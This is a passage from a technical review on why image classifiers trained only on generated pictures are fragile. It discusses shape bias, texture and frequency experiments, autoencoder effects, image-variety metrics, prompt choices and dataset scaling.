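| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but slightly lowered its accuracy on corrupted images. The network trained on the blended images had the highest accuracy, even though its shape bias was the lowest of all the networks trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make the network robust and that the higher shape bias is only a byproduct.

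They also describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs. It did give more shape answers, 46 against 34, but it also gave more texture answers, so its shape bias is lower by the usual ratio. Their main conclusion does not depend on this comparison, since the edge-map network had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary network on either measure and was no more robust.

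*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger set of networks trained on photographs, 48 ResNet50 models that differed only in training. Among those without adversarial training, models with a higher shape bias tended to recognize sketches and other renditions somewhat better, but they were not more robust to corruptions or PGD attacks.

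Among the models trained against attacks, robustness to PGD was highest in those that relied about equally on shape and texture. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these models were very similar, so the pattern may not be causal. Across all 48 models, robustness to PGD had little relation to performance on most of the other tests. Synthetic-only models may therefore be weak under attack and on corrupted images for different reasons.

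A later study, *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025), did find a strong link between shape bias and robustness. It tested 43 classifiers on reduced contrast, filtering and two kinds of noise. Ranking the models by cue-conflict shape bias gave a similar order to ranking them by robustness, with a correlation of 0.793, where 1 means an identical order. Unlike the 48 ResNets, these classifiers had many different architectures. Vision transformers tend to be both more shape-biased and more robust than convolutional networks, which could produce such a correlation even if neither property causes the other. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many reported correlations disappeared once they kept the architecture fixed.

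Heinert and colleagues also found a better predictor, which measures how well a model can use shape and texture separately. Like the shape score of Stillger and colleagues, it uses smoothed copies of the test images, which lack texture, and scrambled ones, which lack shape. With Q_S as accuracy on the smoothed copies, Q_T as accuracy on the scrambled ones and Q_O as accuracy on the originals, their score is

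$$R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

A large ConvNeXt scored 83.8% on the smoothed images, 96.9% on the scrambled ones and 99.6% on the originals, which gives R = 0.91. A CLIP model scored 79.9%, 75.8% and 97.2%, which gives R = 0.80. The CLIP model had a higher shape bias than the ConvNeXt (56% against 35%) but kept less of its accuracy under the distortions (70% against 78%). Across all 43 models, the correlation between R and robustness was 0.951. Part of this correlation is expected, because R itself measures how much accuracy a model keeps under two kinds of damage.

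This may explain the synthetic-only models' results. If their shape bias is high because they use texture poorly, and not because they use shape especially well, they have less other information to use when damage obscures an outline. Poor use of texture would also fit Singh and colleagues' suggestion that generated images lack varied texture. Measuring Q_S and Q_T for SynCLIP and its matched counterpart would be a simple test of this explanation.

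Comparisons among synthetic-only models give only limited support for a link between shape bias and robustness. Singh and colleagues tested versions of the synthetic ViT-B trained on images from three kinds of prompt. With at least four million images, short templates such as "high-quality photo of" followed by the class name gave the highest shape bias, around 70%, and the best relative robustness on ImageNet-C corruptions, at 51–54%. Bare class names gave a higher shape bias than full captions (about 56% versus 42–47%), but relative robustness was 42–44% for both.

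A fragile network may also contain useful features that it hardly uses. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used blurred images to adjust only the scaling and shifting parameters of its normalisation layers. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%, although its filters did not change. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, on photographs and repainted images, raised the network's shape bias and made it more robust to some corruptions.

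SynCLR would be a good candidate for the same experiment because its final layer learned only from ordinary ImageNet photographs. If fitting a new final layer on damaged photographs closed most of the gap to MoCo v3, that would show that the backbone already contains the features needed to classify them. If the gap remained, the backbone probably never learned those features from generated images.

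## Experiments on the images: what generated pictures lack

Synthetic-only models may be fragile because their training images lack something that photographs have. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is ordinary damage such as noise, blur and compression, but they did not test this. Generated images may also get fine detail wrong, so a classifier learns textures that real objects don't have. The images could also be too much alike, showing each class in only a few typical forms. These explanations are compatible, and experiments on the images give some idea of how much each one matters.

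Generated images can reproduce compression damage from their training images. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) examined two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs that were all JPEGs of the same quality. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid, and the generated bedrooms had the same grid. The same two kinds of model did not produce it after training on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images of very mixed quality, so its output might or might not have the grid.

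Adamkiewicz and colleagues observe that newer generators often blur the background and keep the main object clear and centred. People who build training sets may exclude other flaws on purpose. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) describes 60,000 generated images. All the prompts asked for sharp focus, and only a fifth added a difficulty such as slight motion blur. If these classifiers are less robust because their training images lack damage, the missing damage is probably to the main object.

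### Newer generators, worse training images

The most detailed evidence on fine detail and variety comes from the study by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, published in February 2026. They picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and had each of thirteen generators make 500 images per class, or 100,000 in all. The guidance scale was 2 throughout. They then trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each set, with the same settings every time, and tested it on real ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They also tested each network on new images from its own generator. With bare class names as prompts, the results were:

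| Training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
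| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator produced the best training images and the newest produced the worst. Three other small networks showed the same decline from older to newer generators. The least useful training images tended to come from the generators that followed prompts most faithfully, as measured by a standard test of whether objects have the requested colour, number and position.

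The decline is less steady than the two ends of the table suggest. Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 3.5 Medium, both from 2024, gave higher accuracy than any generator from 2023. Three of the weakest results come from SDXL-Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux-schnell, which are distilled versions, trained to make an image in a few steps instead of dozens. Each gave lower accuracy than the full version it came from, by 20 points in the case of SDXL-Turbo. Without these three, average accuracy was 45.5% for 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025. These averages cover only one to five generators per year.

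Using the same guidance scale for every generator simplifies the comparison but may make it unfair. Fan and colleagues found that the scale strongly affects accuracy, and the best value may differ between generators. The decline was also seen with prompts containing only class names, and detailed captions helped the newer generators a lot.

The trend extends beyond classification. In a smaller experiment, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one network to draw boxes around objects and another to outline them. A third network, SAM3, labeled both the real and the generated images. The box-drawing network's average precision, which measures how well it finds objects and places boxes around them, was 20.2 when it was trained on photographs, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image. The outlining network's average overlap with the reference regions was 75.2%,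 49.3% and 12.6%, respectively. Both networks started from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, so they were not synthetic-only models.

### Removing texture and removing structure

To find out what is wrong with the generated images, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. If faulty textures cause the gap between training on generated images and training on photographs, removing texture should narrow the gap, and removing most other information should widen it.

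The researchers removed texture by using a network called Depth Anything V2 to convert every image to a depth map, in which brightness shows only the estimated distance to each point. A depth map of a goldfish keeps the outline of its body and fins but not its scales or orange color. They trained a ResNet50 on depth maps of generated images and tested it on depth maps of photographs.

For the opposite test, they used BagNet, a network that processes each 9 × 9 pixel patch of an image separately and then combines the results. It can therefore use the scales of a goldfish but not the arrangement of its fins.

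The gap was smaller with depth maps than with colour images, and much larger with patches. Detailed captions improved the results for colour images and depth maps but hardly changed those for patches. Better captions can evidently change what a generator draws and where, but not how it renders surfaces.

This result fits the suggestion by Singh and colleagues that generated images lack varied textures, but textures that are varied but wrong would give the same result. A 9 × 9 patch also contains colour and pieces of edge, so "texture" here means everything very local. Generators whose colour images made better training data also did better on depth maps, so their advantage came at least partly from structure.

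### Coarse and fine detail

An image can also be divided by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole frame to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The low frequencies contain the broad areas of light and dark, and the high frequencies contain fine detail such as fur. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones. The highest frequency that a grid of pixels can represent is the Nyquist frequency, which is one light-dark cycle for every two pixels.

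Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet50 on filtered images of each kind. Their description wrongly assigns frequencies up to 0.2 of the Nyquist frequency to the high-pass filter and those above 0.8 to the low-pass filter. They probably just swapped the two ranges, and the low-pass images actually kept the lowest fifth of the frequencies and the high-pass images the highest fifth. Low-pass filtering lowered the accuracy of a network trained on photographs from 73.0% to 64.5%, which supports this reading, because removing only the highest fifth should have lowered it much less.

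Results for low-pass images closely followed those for unfiltered images. The gap between generated and real training data was larger with high-pass images, especially for the generators that otherwise did best. Captions again helped mainly with the coarse part of the image. These results agree with the depth and patch tests but are not fully independent evidence, since texture consists largely of high frequencies.

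Researchers who detect fake images had noticed such problems earlier. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues compared images from fifteen generators with real ones, using 1,000 images from each source. They averaged the power spectrum, which shows how much of an image's variation lies at each frequency. In photographs, power falls with frequency f roughly as

$$S(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2$$

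so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Images from nearly all the generators departed from this curve in the middle and high frequencies. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite this work as showing a shift towards high frequencies, but Corvi and colleagues describe something different. Photographs were generally, though not always, richer than generated images at intermediate frequencies.

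The images also contained traces of how the generators work, which the researchers found by removing the visible content of each image with a denoising filter and averaging what was left. Some generators of the same type as Stable Diffusion enlarge their compressed grid by a factor of 4 when they turn it into pixels, and their images had sharp peaks at frequencies that were multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. In a version that enlarged the grid by a factor of 8, the peaks were at multiples of 1/8. Strong JPEG compression hid these traces completely, so a network that learned to use them could easily lose them in a compressed picture.

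### Photographs passed through the autoencoder

Fine detail might go wrong in the denoiser, which determines the content of the compressed grid, or in the autoencoder, which converts between grid and pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested the autoencoder separately. They compressed their 100,000 real training photographs, decoded them again and trained on the result. The reconstructed photographs keep their subjects, compositions and backgrounds and differ only in small details. The networks were then tested on unaltered photographs, with these results:

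| Accuracy on | No autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | SDXL autoencoder | Flux autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| High frequencies only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Low frequencies only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

The autoencoder considerably degrades fine detail. Accuracy on the high frequencies fell by about 14 points, more than a quarter of its original value. But overall accuracy fell by only two to three points, presumably because a network can do nearly as well with coarser information.

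Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of photographs lowered clean accuracy by 27.5 points, while passing photographs through the same generator's autoencoder lowered it by 2.5. On this evidence, the autoencoder accounts for about a tenth of the gap. It also can't explain why newer generators do worse. The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, yet training on generated images gave 45.5% accuracy with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 19.3% with Flux-dev.

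Results on medical images are similar. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) compares five families of autoencoders on four datasets and reports that classifiers trained on reconstructed images matched those trained on the originals. Classifiers that worked directly on the compressed grids did much worse, by more than 18 points on one set of skin images. The grids apparently hold the information needed for diagnosis, but in a form that is harder to learn from.

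### Artefacts or wrong content?

A different experiment starts with real photographs and makes them gradually more synthetic. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated images add anything to the photographs the generator learned from. They searched Stable Diffusion's training collection for photographs of the classes they needed and compared these with images Stable Diffusion generated for the same classes. They used both to fine-tune a CLIP model that had already learned from two billion real images, so none of their classifiers was trained only on generated images.

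The original model classified aircraft types with 64.9% accuracy when its final layer was fitted on real labelled photographs. Fine-tuning the model on 139,000 generated images before fitting that layer raised accuracy to 68.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. The generated aircraft looked like aircraft but often had the wrong details. For example, a real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated ones did not.

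To separate such mistakes from low-level artefacts, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The amount of noise, γ, runs from 0 to 1. With a little noise, the generator redraws only the surface of the picture. With more, it also redraws details such as engines and wheels. They found that:

- On aircraft, any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy.
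- On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall noticeably until γ reached 0.5.
- At γ = 0.5, the redrawn photographs had strong artefacts but mostly correct content, and they were still clearly better training data than fully generated images.
- On aircraft, the redrawn photographs stayed ahead even from γ = 0.6 upwards, where the redrawing damaged the engines and wheels.

Geng and colleagues suspect that the heavily redrawn aircraft still helped because they kept the composition of real photographs. Artefacts therefore matter, particularly when classes differ in small details, but much of the shortfall comes from what the images show. The autoencoder test supports the same conclusion. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) reports that, in a similar procedure, the more of the generation process real images went through, the less of the real data's variety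 they covered.

### Coverage and density

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured variety with two scores from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. A pretrained network first turns every image into a point in feature space. Around each real image X_i, one then draws a sphere B_i that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. The spheres are small where real images are common and large where they are rare. With N real images and M generated images Y_j, the scores are

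$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[Y_j \in B_i\bigr], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{at least one } Y_j \in B_i\bigr]$$

where **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of real images with a generated image in their sphere. Density is the number of spheres that an average generated image falls into, divided by k.

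Suppose there are 100 real pictures of cats, k is 5, and a generator makes 100 nearly identical cats that all fall into the same ten spheres. Density is 10/5 = 2, and coverage is 10/100 = 10%. The generated cats are all very typical, but they leave out 90% of the real ones.

If the generated images came from the same distribution as the real ones, expected density would be 1 and expected coverage would be slightly below 1. The sphere around a real image contains no generated images only if its k nearest images are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2^k when the two sets are the same size. With k = 5, expected coverage is about 97%.

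Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed density and coverage on 100,000 images, using the image encoder of a CLIP model. Classifiers were more accurate on photographs when their training images had higher coverage and lower density. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density, which suggests that they repeatedly produce a few typical pictures. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density and low coverage. Their images differed in kind from photographs rather than crowding around typical ones. SDXL, for instance, tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt does not ask for a photograph.

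Neither density nor coverage is fully reliable. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) describes a simulation in which coverage stayed at 1 while the variety of the generated points increased several times. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows. Using the same sample size for every generator here limits the second problem. The link between coverage and accuracy is also only a correlation across generators that differ in many other ways.

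Other studies also find that current generators lack variety. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that SDXL-Turbo and Flux-schnell, two of the weakest generators in the table above, produce surprisingly similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. The pictures became much more varied when the researchers adjusted the starting noise instead of drawing it at random, so these generators can produce variety but rarely do so by default. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people judge variety one attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples, and also concluded that current generators often produce similar pictures.

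One cause may be tuning generators to human taste. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains that this tuning usually rewards each image separately, so the generator scores best by repeating whatever kind of image people like most. The results include nearly identical faces seen from similar angles. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also say the newer generators tend towards a narrow range of attractive images, but they did not test whether tuning caused this.

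### Easy to recognise, hard to learn from

Narrow training data would also explain why a network trained on photographs recognises generated images fairly well, but a network trained on generated images recognises photographs poorly. This difference has grown with newer generators.

The scores on generated test images, in the last column of the first table, show that the training itself worked. The network trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new pictures from Qwen-Image but 9.9% of photographs. The task it learned was too easy. If every generated goldfish is bright orange, seen from the side and in the middle of the frame, a network can recognise it with a crude rule that fails on a photograph of a pale goldfish half hidden by weeds. A network trained on photographs has to learn a rule that works for both fish, so it recognises the generated one easily.

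A high score on generated test images does not mean that the training set is good. SDXL-Turbo had the highest such score in the study, 99.2%, but the second-lowest accuracy on photographs.

Khan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with GenSyn10, whose images come from three generators released in late 2025. The set has the same ten classes and the same tiny format, 32 × 32 pixels, as CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs. They took 17 networks trained on CIFAR-10, tested them on the generated images, then fine-tuned them on generated images and tested them on both sets again. Four of the networks show the range of results:

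| Network | Photographs, before | Generated, before | Photographs, after | Generated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.66% | 84.73% | 52.02% | 98.73% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 98.28% | 96.40% | 73.63% | 99.81% |
| Swin-Base | 98.83% | 96.86% | 94.50% | 99.79% |
| ViT-Base | 94.97% | 92.77% | 95.12% | 99.85% |

The ResNet50 lost 9 points when tested on generated images instead of photographs, but after fine-tuning on generated images, it was 47 points worse on photographs. The two transformers, Swin and ViT, lost little or nothing. Their architecture may not be the reason, because Khan and colleagues fine-tuned them with a lower learning rate, which changes a network less. All these networks were first trained on photographs, so the drop measures forgetting. A network trained from scratch on generated images might behave differently.

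Khan and colleagues generated the images at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank them by a factor of 16, which should remove most of the fine detail that an autoencoder distorts. The ResNet50 still lost much of its ability to recognise photographs, so pixel-level artefacts are unlikely to be the main reason. Khan and colleagues also found that the generated images covered little of the variety in CIFAR-10, which they attribute to smooth textures that lack the natural noise of photographs. Singh and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but neither has been tested.

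### Fingerprints of recent generators

The newest generator that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used dates from August 2025. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (November 2026), Peng, Li and colleagues studied later generators, though they did not train object classifiers on the images. They gave the same prompts to HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, then the four highest-ranked open generators on a public leaderboard, and trained a ResNet50 to tell which generator had made each image. The ResNet50 was right every time on classes it had not seen in training. People who compared two generators at a time were right 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

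Texture was again the most informative feature. A small network given only 38 numbers describing an image's texture identified the generator with 99.76% accuracy. The same approach reached 98.33% on four commercial generators, including ones from OpenAI and Google.

But the generators also differ in larger features. A ResNet50 correctly identified the generator 88% of the time from a depth map alone and 60% from just the outline of the object, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen-Image produced the largest objects on average and tended to produce dark and green backgrounds, while FLUX.2 tended to produce warm colours.

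These fingerprints are hard to remove. Accuracy remained at 100% after heavy blurring and at 98% when noise made up 80% of each image. Passing all the images through the same autoencoder made no difference, so the fingerprints cannot come only from each generator's own decoder. But Peng and colleagues retrained the network on the altered images in each test. The results therefore show that the altered images still contained the fingerprints, but not that a network trained on unaltered images could still detect them.

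If all the training images come from one generator, they share the same fingerprint, which therefore cannot help a classifier tell goldfish from shopping carts and is probably not a shortcut in the usual sense. The more likely problem is that the classifier has only seen goldfish with this generator's textures, object sizes and backgrounds. Mixing images from several generators might help, since these characteristics differ between generators, but any that they share would remain.

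### The missing test on corrupted images

These experiments measured accuracy on clean test images. None tested an object classifier on noisy, blurred or compressed photographs, and Geng and colleagues explicitly left robustness to later work. The claim that wrong textures or low coverage make synthetic-only models fragile is therefore an inference from clean accuracy.

It isn't obvious that flaws in the fine detail of generated images would make classifiers trained on them less robust. If that detail is a poor guide to the fine detail in photographs, a network that relied on coarse structure would do better on both clean and compressed images, because JPEG compression and pixelation mostly destroy fine detail. Yet synthetic-only models do badly on both kinds of damage. They may rely on fine detail in the unusually clean form that generators produce, which even slight damage would disrupt.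 Low variety could also cause fragility, because a network trained only on typical examples has had little training on difficult ones, such as damaged photographs.

The simplest check would be to run Adamkiewicz and colleagues' classifiers on corrupted photographs. This would need no new training, and ImageNet-C already contains corrupted copies of their test photographs. The networks trained on reconstructed photographs would be the most informative. They were trained on the same scenes as the network trained on the originals and are nearly as accurate on clean images, so low accuracy and lack of variety could hardly explain a difference in robustness. If they lost much more accuracy to noise and compression than that network did, the autoencoder's damage to fine detail would be a likely cause of fragility. If they held up about as well, the cause would more likely be the content or variety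 of generated images, or the textures the denoiser produces.

One could test Singh and colleagues' explanation by adding noise, blur and compression to generated images in roughly the amounts found in web photographs, training a new classifier on them, and evaluating it on other kinds of damage, such as snow and pixelation. Any improvement would have to be compared with the effect of the same treatment on a classifier trained on photographs, because deliberately damaging training images often makes such classifiers more robust too.

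## Experiments on the recipe: prompts and the number of images

Anyone making a synthetic training set can change the prompts, the number of images and the guidance scale without changing the generator or the classifier. Singh and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt is crucial for robustness. Their measurements support this for common corruptions, context, shape bias and calibration, but the prompt made almost no difference to adversarial robustness.

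### Class names, captions and templates

Singh and colleagues compared twelve versions of the synthetic ViT-B, which Fan and colleagues had trained on 1, 4, 8 or 16 million images generated from one of three types of prompt. The first type was the bare class name. For the second, Fan and colleagues captioned ImageNet's training photographs with BLIP-2 and put the class name in front of each caption, as in "Tench, a man holding a fish". The third was a set of 80 short templates, such as "a photo of the large tench", which OpenAI had written for zero-shot classification with CLIP.

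The table below gives the results with 16 million images. The last column shows the benchmark's ViT-B trained on 1.2 million photographs, and the background gaps are in percentage points.

| Measure | Class names | Captions | Templates | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 51% | 60% | 55% | 77% |
| Share of accuracy kept, ImageNet-C | 42% | 44% | 54% | 65% |
| Share of accuracy kept, FGSM | 17% | 17% | 18% | 36% |
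| Context score CB₂ | 50% | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape bias | 56% | 45% | 69% | – |
| BG-Gap | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| FPR@95 on SUN397 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 | – |

The best type of prompt depends on the measure. Captions gave the highest clean accuracy, the best calibration and a context score above that of every supervised baseline in the benchmark. Templates gave the highest shape bias and clearly the best robustness to corruptions, but they made the model worse at recognising unfamiliar images. The differences in background gap are too small to mean much.

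Templates closed about half of the gap to the real-data ViT-B in the share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-C. The model trained on template images still classified only about 30% of the corrupted photographs correctly, compared with 50% for the real-data model. Accuracy was 26% with captions and 21% with class names.

Under FGSM, results for the three types of prompt differed by at most three points at every dataset size. Among the prompts tested, therefore, better ones did not defend against attacks.

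### Why might templates help against corruptions?

Singh and colleagues suggest that more descriptive text produces more varied images. The diversity scores that Fan and colleagues measured on smaller sets of such images support this only in part. The scores were 0.72 for class names, 0.76 for captions and 0.79 for templates, the same order as for corruption robustness. But robustness rose by 2 points from class names to captions and by 10 from captions to templates, while diversity rose by about the same amount each time, so something about the templates other than diversity probably matters too.

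One possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Singh and colleagues give "high-quality photo of" as an example, but this phrase is not in the full list of 80 templates that Bansal and Grover print in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*. Eight of those templates describe a low-resolution, blurry, pixelated or "jpeg corrupted" photo. Pixelation, JPEG compression and motion blur, all from ImageNet-C, are three of the five corruptions in this test. If Stable Diffusion follows such prompts and every template is used equally often, a tenth of the training images have damage similar to that in the test.

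None of these studies tested this hypothesis. If it is right, the templates' advantage is weaker evidence of robustness to damage absent from a model's training images, which Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure.

A rival explanation is also possible, because another 34 templates on the list call for something other than an ordinary photograph of the object, such as a painting, a tattoo, a cartoon or an origami version. Training on these images is a little like training on repainted photographs. The templates increased both robustness and shape bias, as repainted photographs did in the experiments by Mummadi and colleagues.

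Results for the individual corruptions would help separate the explanations, but Singh and colleagues report only the average for this experiment. If the damage templates are responsible, the gain should be largest for pixelation, compression and blur, whereas varied styles should also help against shot noise and snow. Training again without the eight damage templates would be a more direct test.

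Some evidence also suggests that the damage templates are not enough. Bansal and Grover used the same 80 templates for the classifiers that scored only 3.3% on ImageNet-C at its highest severity, roughly a ninth of their clean accuracy of about 30%. Those classifiers were mostly small convolutional networks trained on 1.3 million images, though, so they are not a close match for the ViT-B.

### Many templates or the right one?

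Bansal and Grover also compared varied templates with single ones. They trained three convolutional networks on 130,000 photographs of 100 ImageNet classes, then repeated the training with an equal number of generated images added. These are not synthetic-only models, but the photographs stayed the same, so differences between the added sets come from the prompts. The average accuracies were:

| Added images | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Renditions | ObjectNet |
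|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 28.6% | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| "a photo of a ..." | 87.4% | 35.7% | 59.5% | 44.9% |
| "a rendition of a ..." | 87.4% | 46.3% | 67.8% | 46.5% |
| All 80 templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 47.5% |

ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against new backgrounds and at unusual angles.

Bansal and Grover conclude that varied templates are better than repeated sampling from a few. The table supports this, but what the prompts describe seems to matter more than how many different prompts there are. Changing the word "photo" to "rendition" achieved most of the improvement. On sketches it added 10.6 points, and the other templates added only 2.1 more.

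Fan and colleagues found something similar for clean accuracy in synthetic-only models. With 1.3 million images and a guidance scale of 2, accuracy was 49.3% with 7 CLIP templates and 49.9% with all 80.

### Captions that come from photographs

Fan and colleagues tested eight types of prompt. These six show the range, again with 1.3 million images and a guidance scale of 2:

| Prompt | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy |
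|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence that a language model wrote from the class name | 0.315 | 0.850 | 38.4% |
| Class name, hypernyms and place | 0.381 | 0.836 | 43.9% |
| Class name and dictionary definition | 0.615 | 0.696 | 45.1% |
| Class name | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.8% |
| 80 templates | 0.510 | 0.790 | 49.9% |
| Class name and caption of an ImageNet photograph | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0% |

Adding words to the prompt does not always improve the classifier. The automatically written sentences produced the most varied images but the worst classifier, because many of the images no longer showed the intended class. For example, one sentence for "shopping cart" was "the cart is a perfect place for shopping". Definitions made the images slightly easier to recognise but less varied, and accuracy was lower than with bare class names. Captions increased variety with little loss of recognisability.

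A classifier trained with these captions is still synthetic-only by the usual definition, because all its training images come from the generator. But the captions contain information from 1.3 million photographs, including which objects, people and places appear with each class and how often. The man in the tench caption, for example, came from a real picture. Part of the captions' advantage in accuracy and context may therefore come from the photographs rather than from the longer text.

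This matters in practice because someone who lacks photographs cannot caption them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also took their captions from real training images, and they call this a best case that is usually impractical. For a developer with only a list of classes, the relevant rows of the first table are class names and templates, with 51% and 55% clean accuracy. A modern language model might write better captions than the older one in this experiment. SynCLR's captions came from Llama 2 and needed no photographs, but none of these studies compared such captions with ones taken from photographs in the same supervised setup.

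A generator can also use more information from real images than a caption provides. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), the generators take feature vectors from networks such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 instead of text. A ResNet50 trained on the generated images was more accurate than one trained on the real dataset once the generated set was three times as large. It reached 78.8% accuracy with DINOv3 vectors. The vectors probably describe real training photographs and, if so, this method is even further from training without photographs.

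### Where more images stop helping

Generated images cost only computing time, so a developer might hope to make up for weak images with more of them. The 2023 study by Fan and colleagues is still the largest test of this idea for supervised classifiers. They expected the loss on real test images, L, to follow a power law in the number of training images, D:

$$L_D \propto D^{-k}$$

The exponent k, which the paper calls scaling ability, measures how much a larger training set helps. If k is 0.1, doubling the number of images lowers the loss by about 7%, whatever the starting size.

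Generated images followed this law from 125,000 to about 4 million images, with a smaller k than photographs. Beyond 4 million, the improvement slowed. The table shows accuracy on four real test sets at a guidance scale of 2:

| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 68.8% | 18.7% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| Class names, 1 million | 39.1% | 5.0% | 41.0% | 23.0% |
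| Class names, 4 million | 44.3% | 7.9% | 49.2% | 29.6% |
| Class names, 64 million | 46.0% | 9.4% | 52.5% | 32.4% |
| Captions, 1 million | 45.3% | 7.2% | 35.7% | 19.5% |
| Captions, 4 million | 52.7% | 12.5% | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Captions, 64 million | 55.0% | 16.0% | 53.2% | 32.2% |
| Templates, 1 million | 40.4% | 5.1% | 52.9% | 33.5% |
| Templates, 4 million | 47.4% | 9.5% | 66.4% | 42.6% |
| Templates, 64 million | 49.6% | 11.5% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

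On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, increasing the training set from 1 to 4 million images generated from class names raised accuracy by 5.2 points, but increasing it from 4 to 64 million added only 1.7. A network trained on 250,000 photographs scored 45.1%, almost as high as the one trained on 64 million images generated from class names. A network trained on 500,000 photographs scored slightly higher than the one trained on 64 million images generated from captions.

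Robustness levelled off at about the same point. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-C rose from 44% to 51% to 54% as the number of template images grew from 1 to 4 to 8 million, and stayed at 54% with 16 million. With class names, it rose from 39% to 42% between 1 and 4 million images and then stopped rising. Relative robustness to FGSM also improved little after 4 million images. Calibration improved for longer, but slowly.

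Even the early gains may come partly from longer training rather than the extra images. Fan and colleagues trained for 95,000 steps on 1 million images and 285,000 steps on 4 million.

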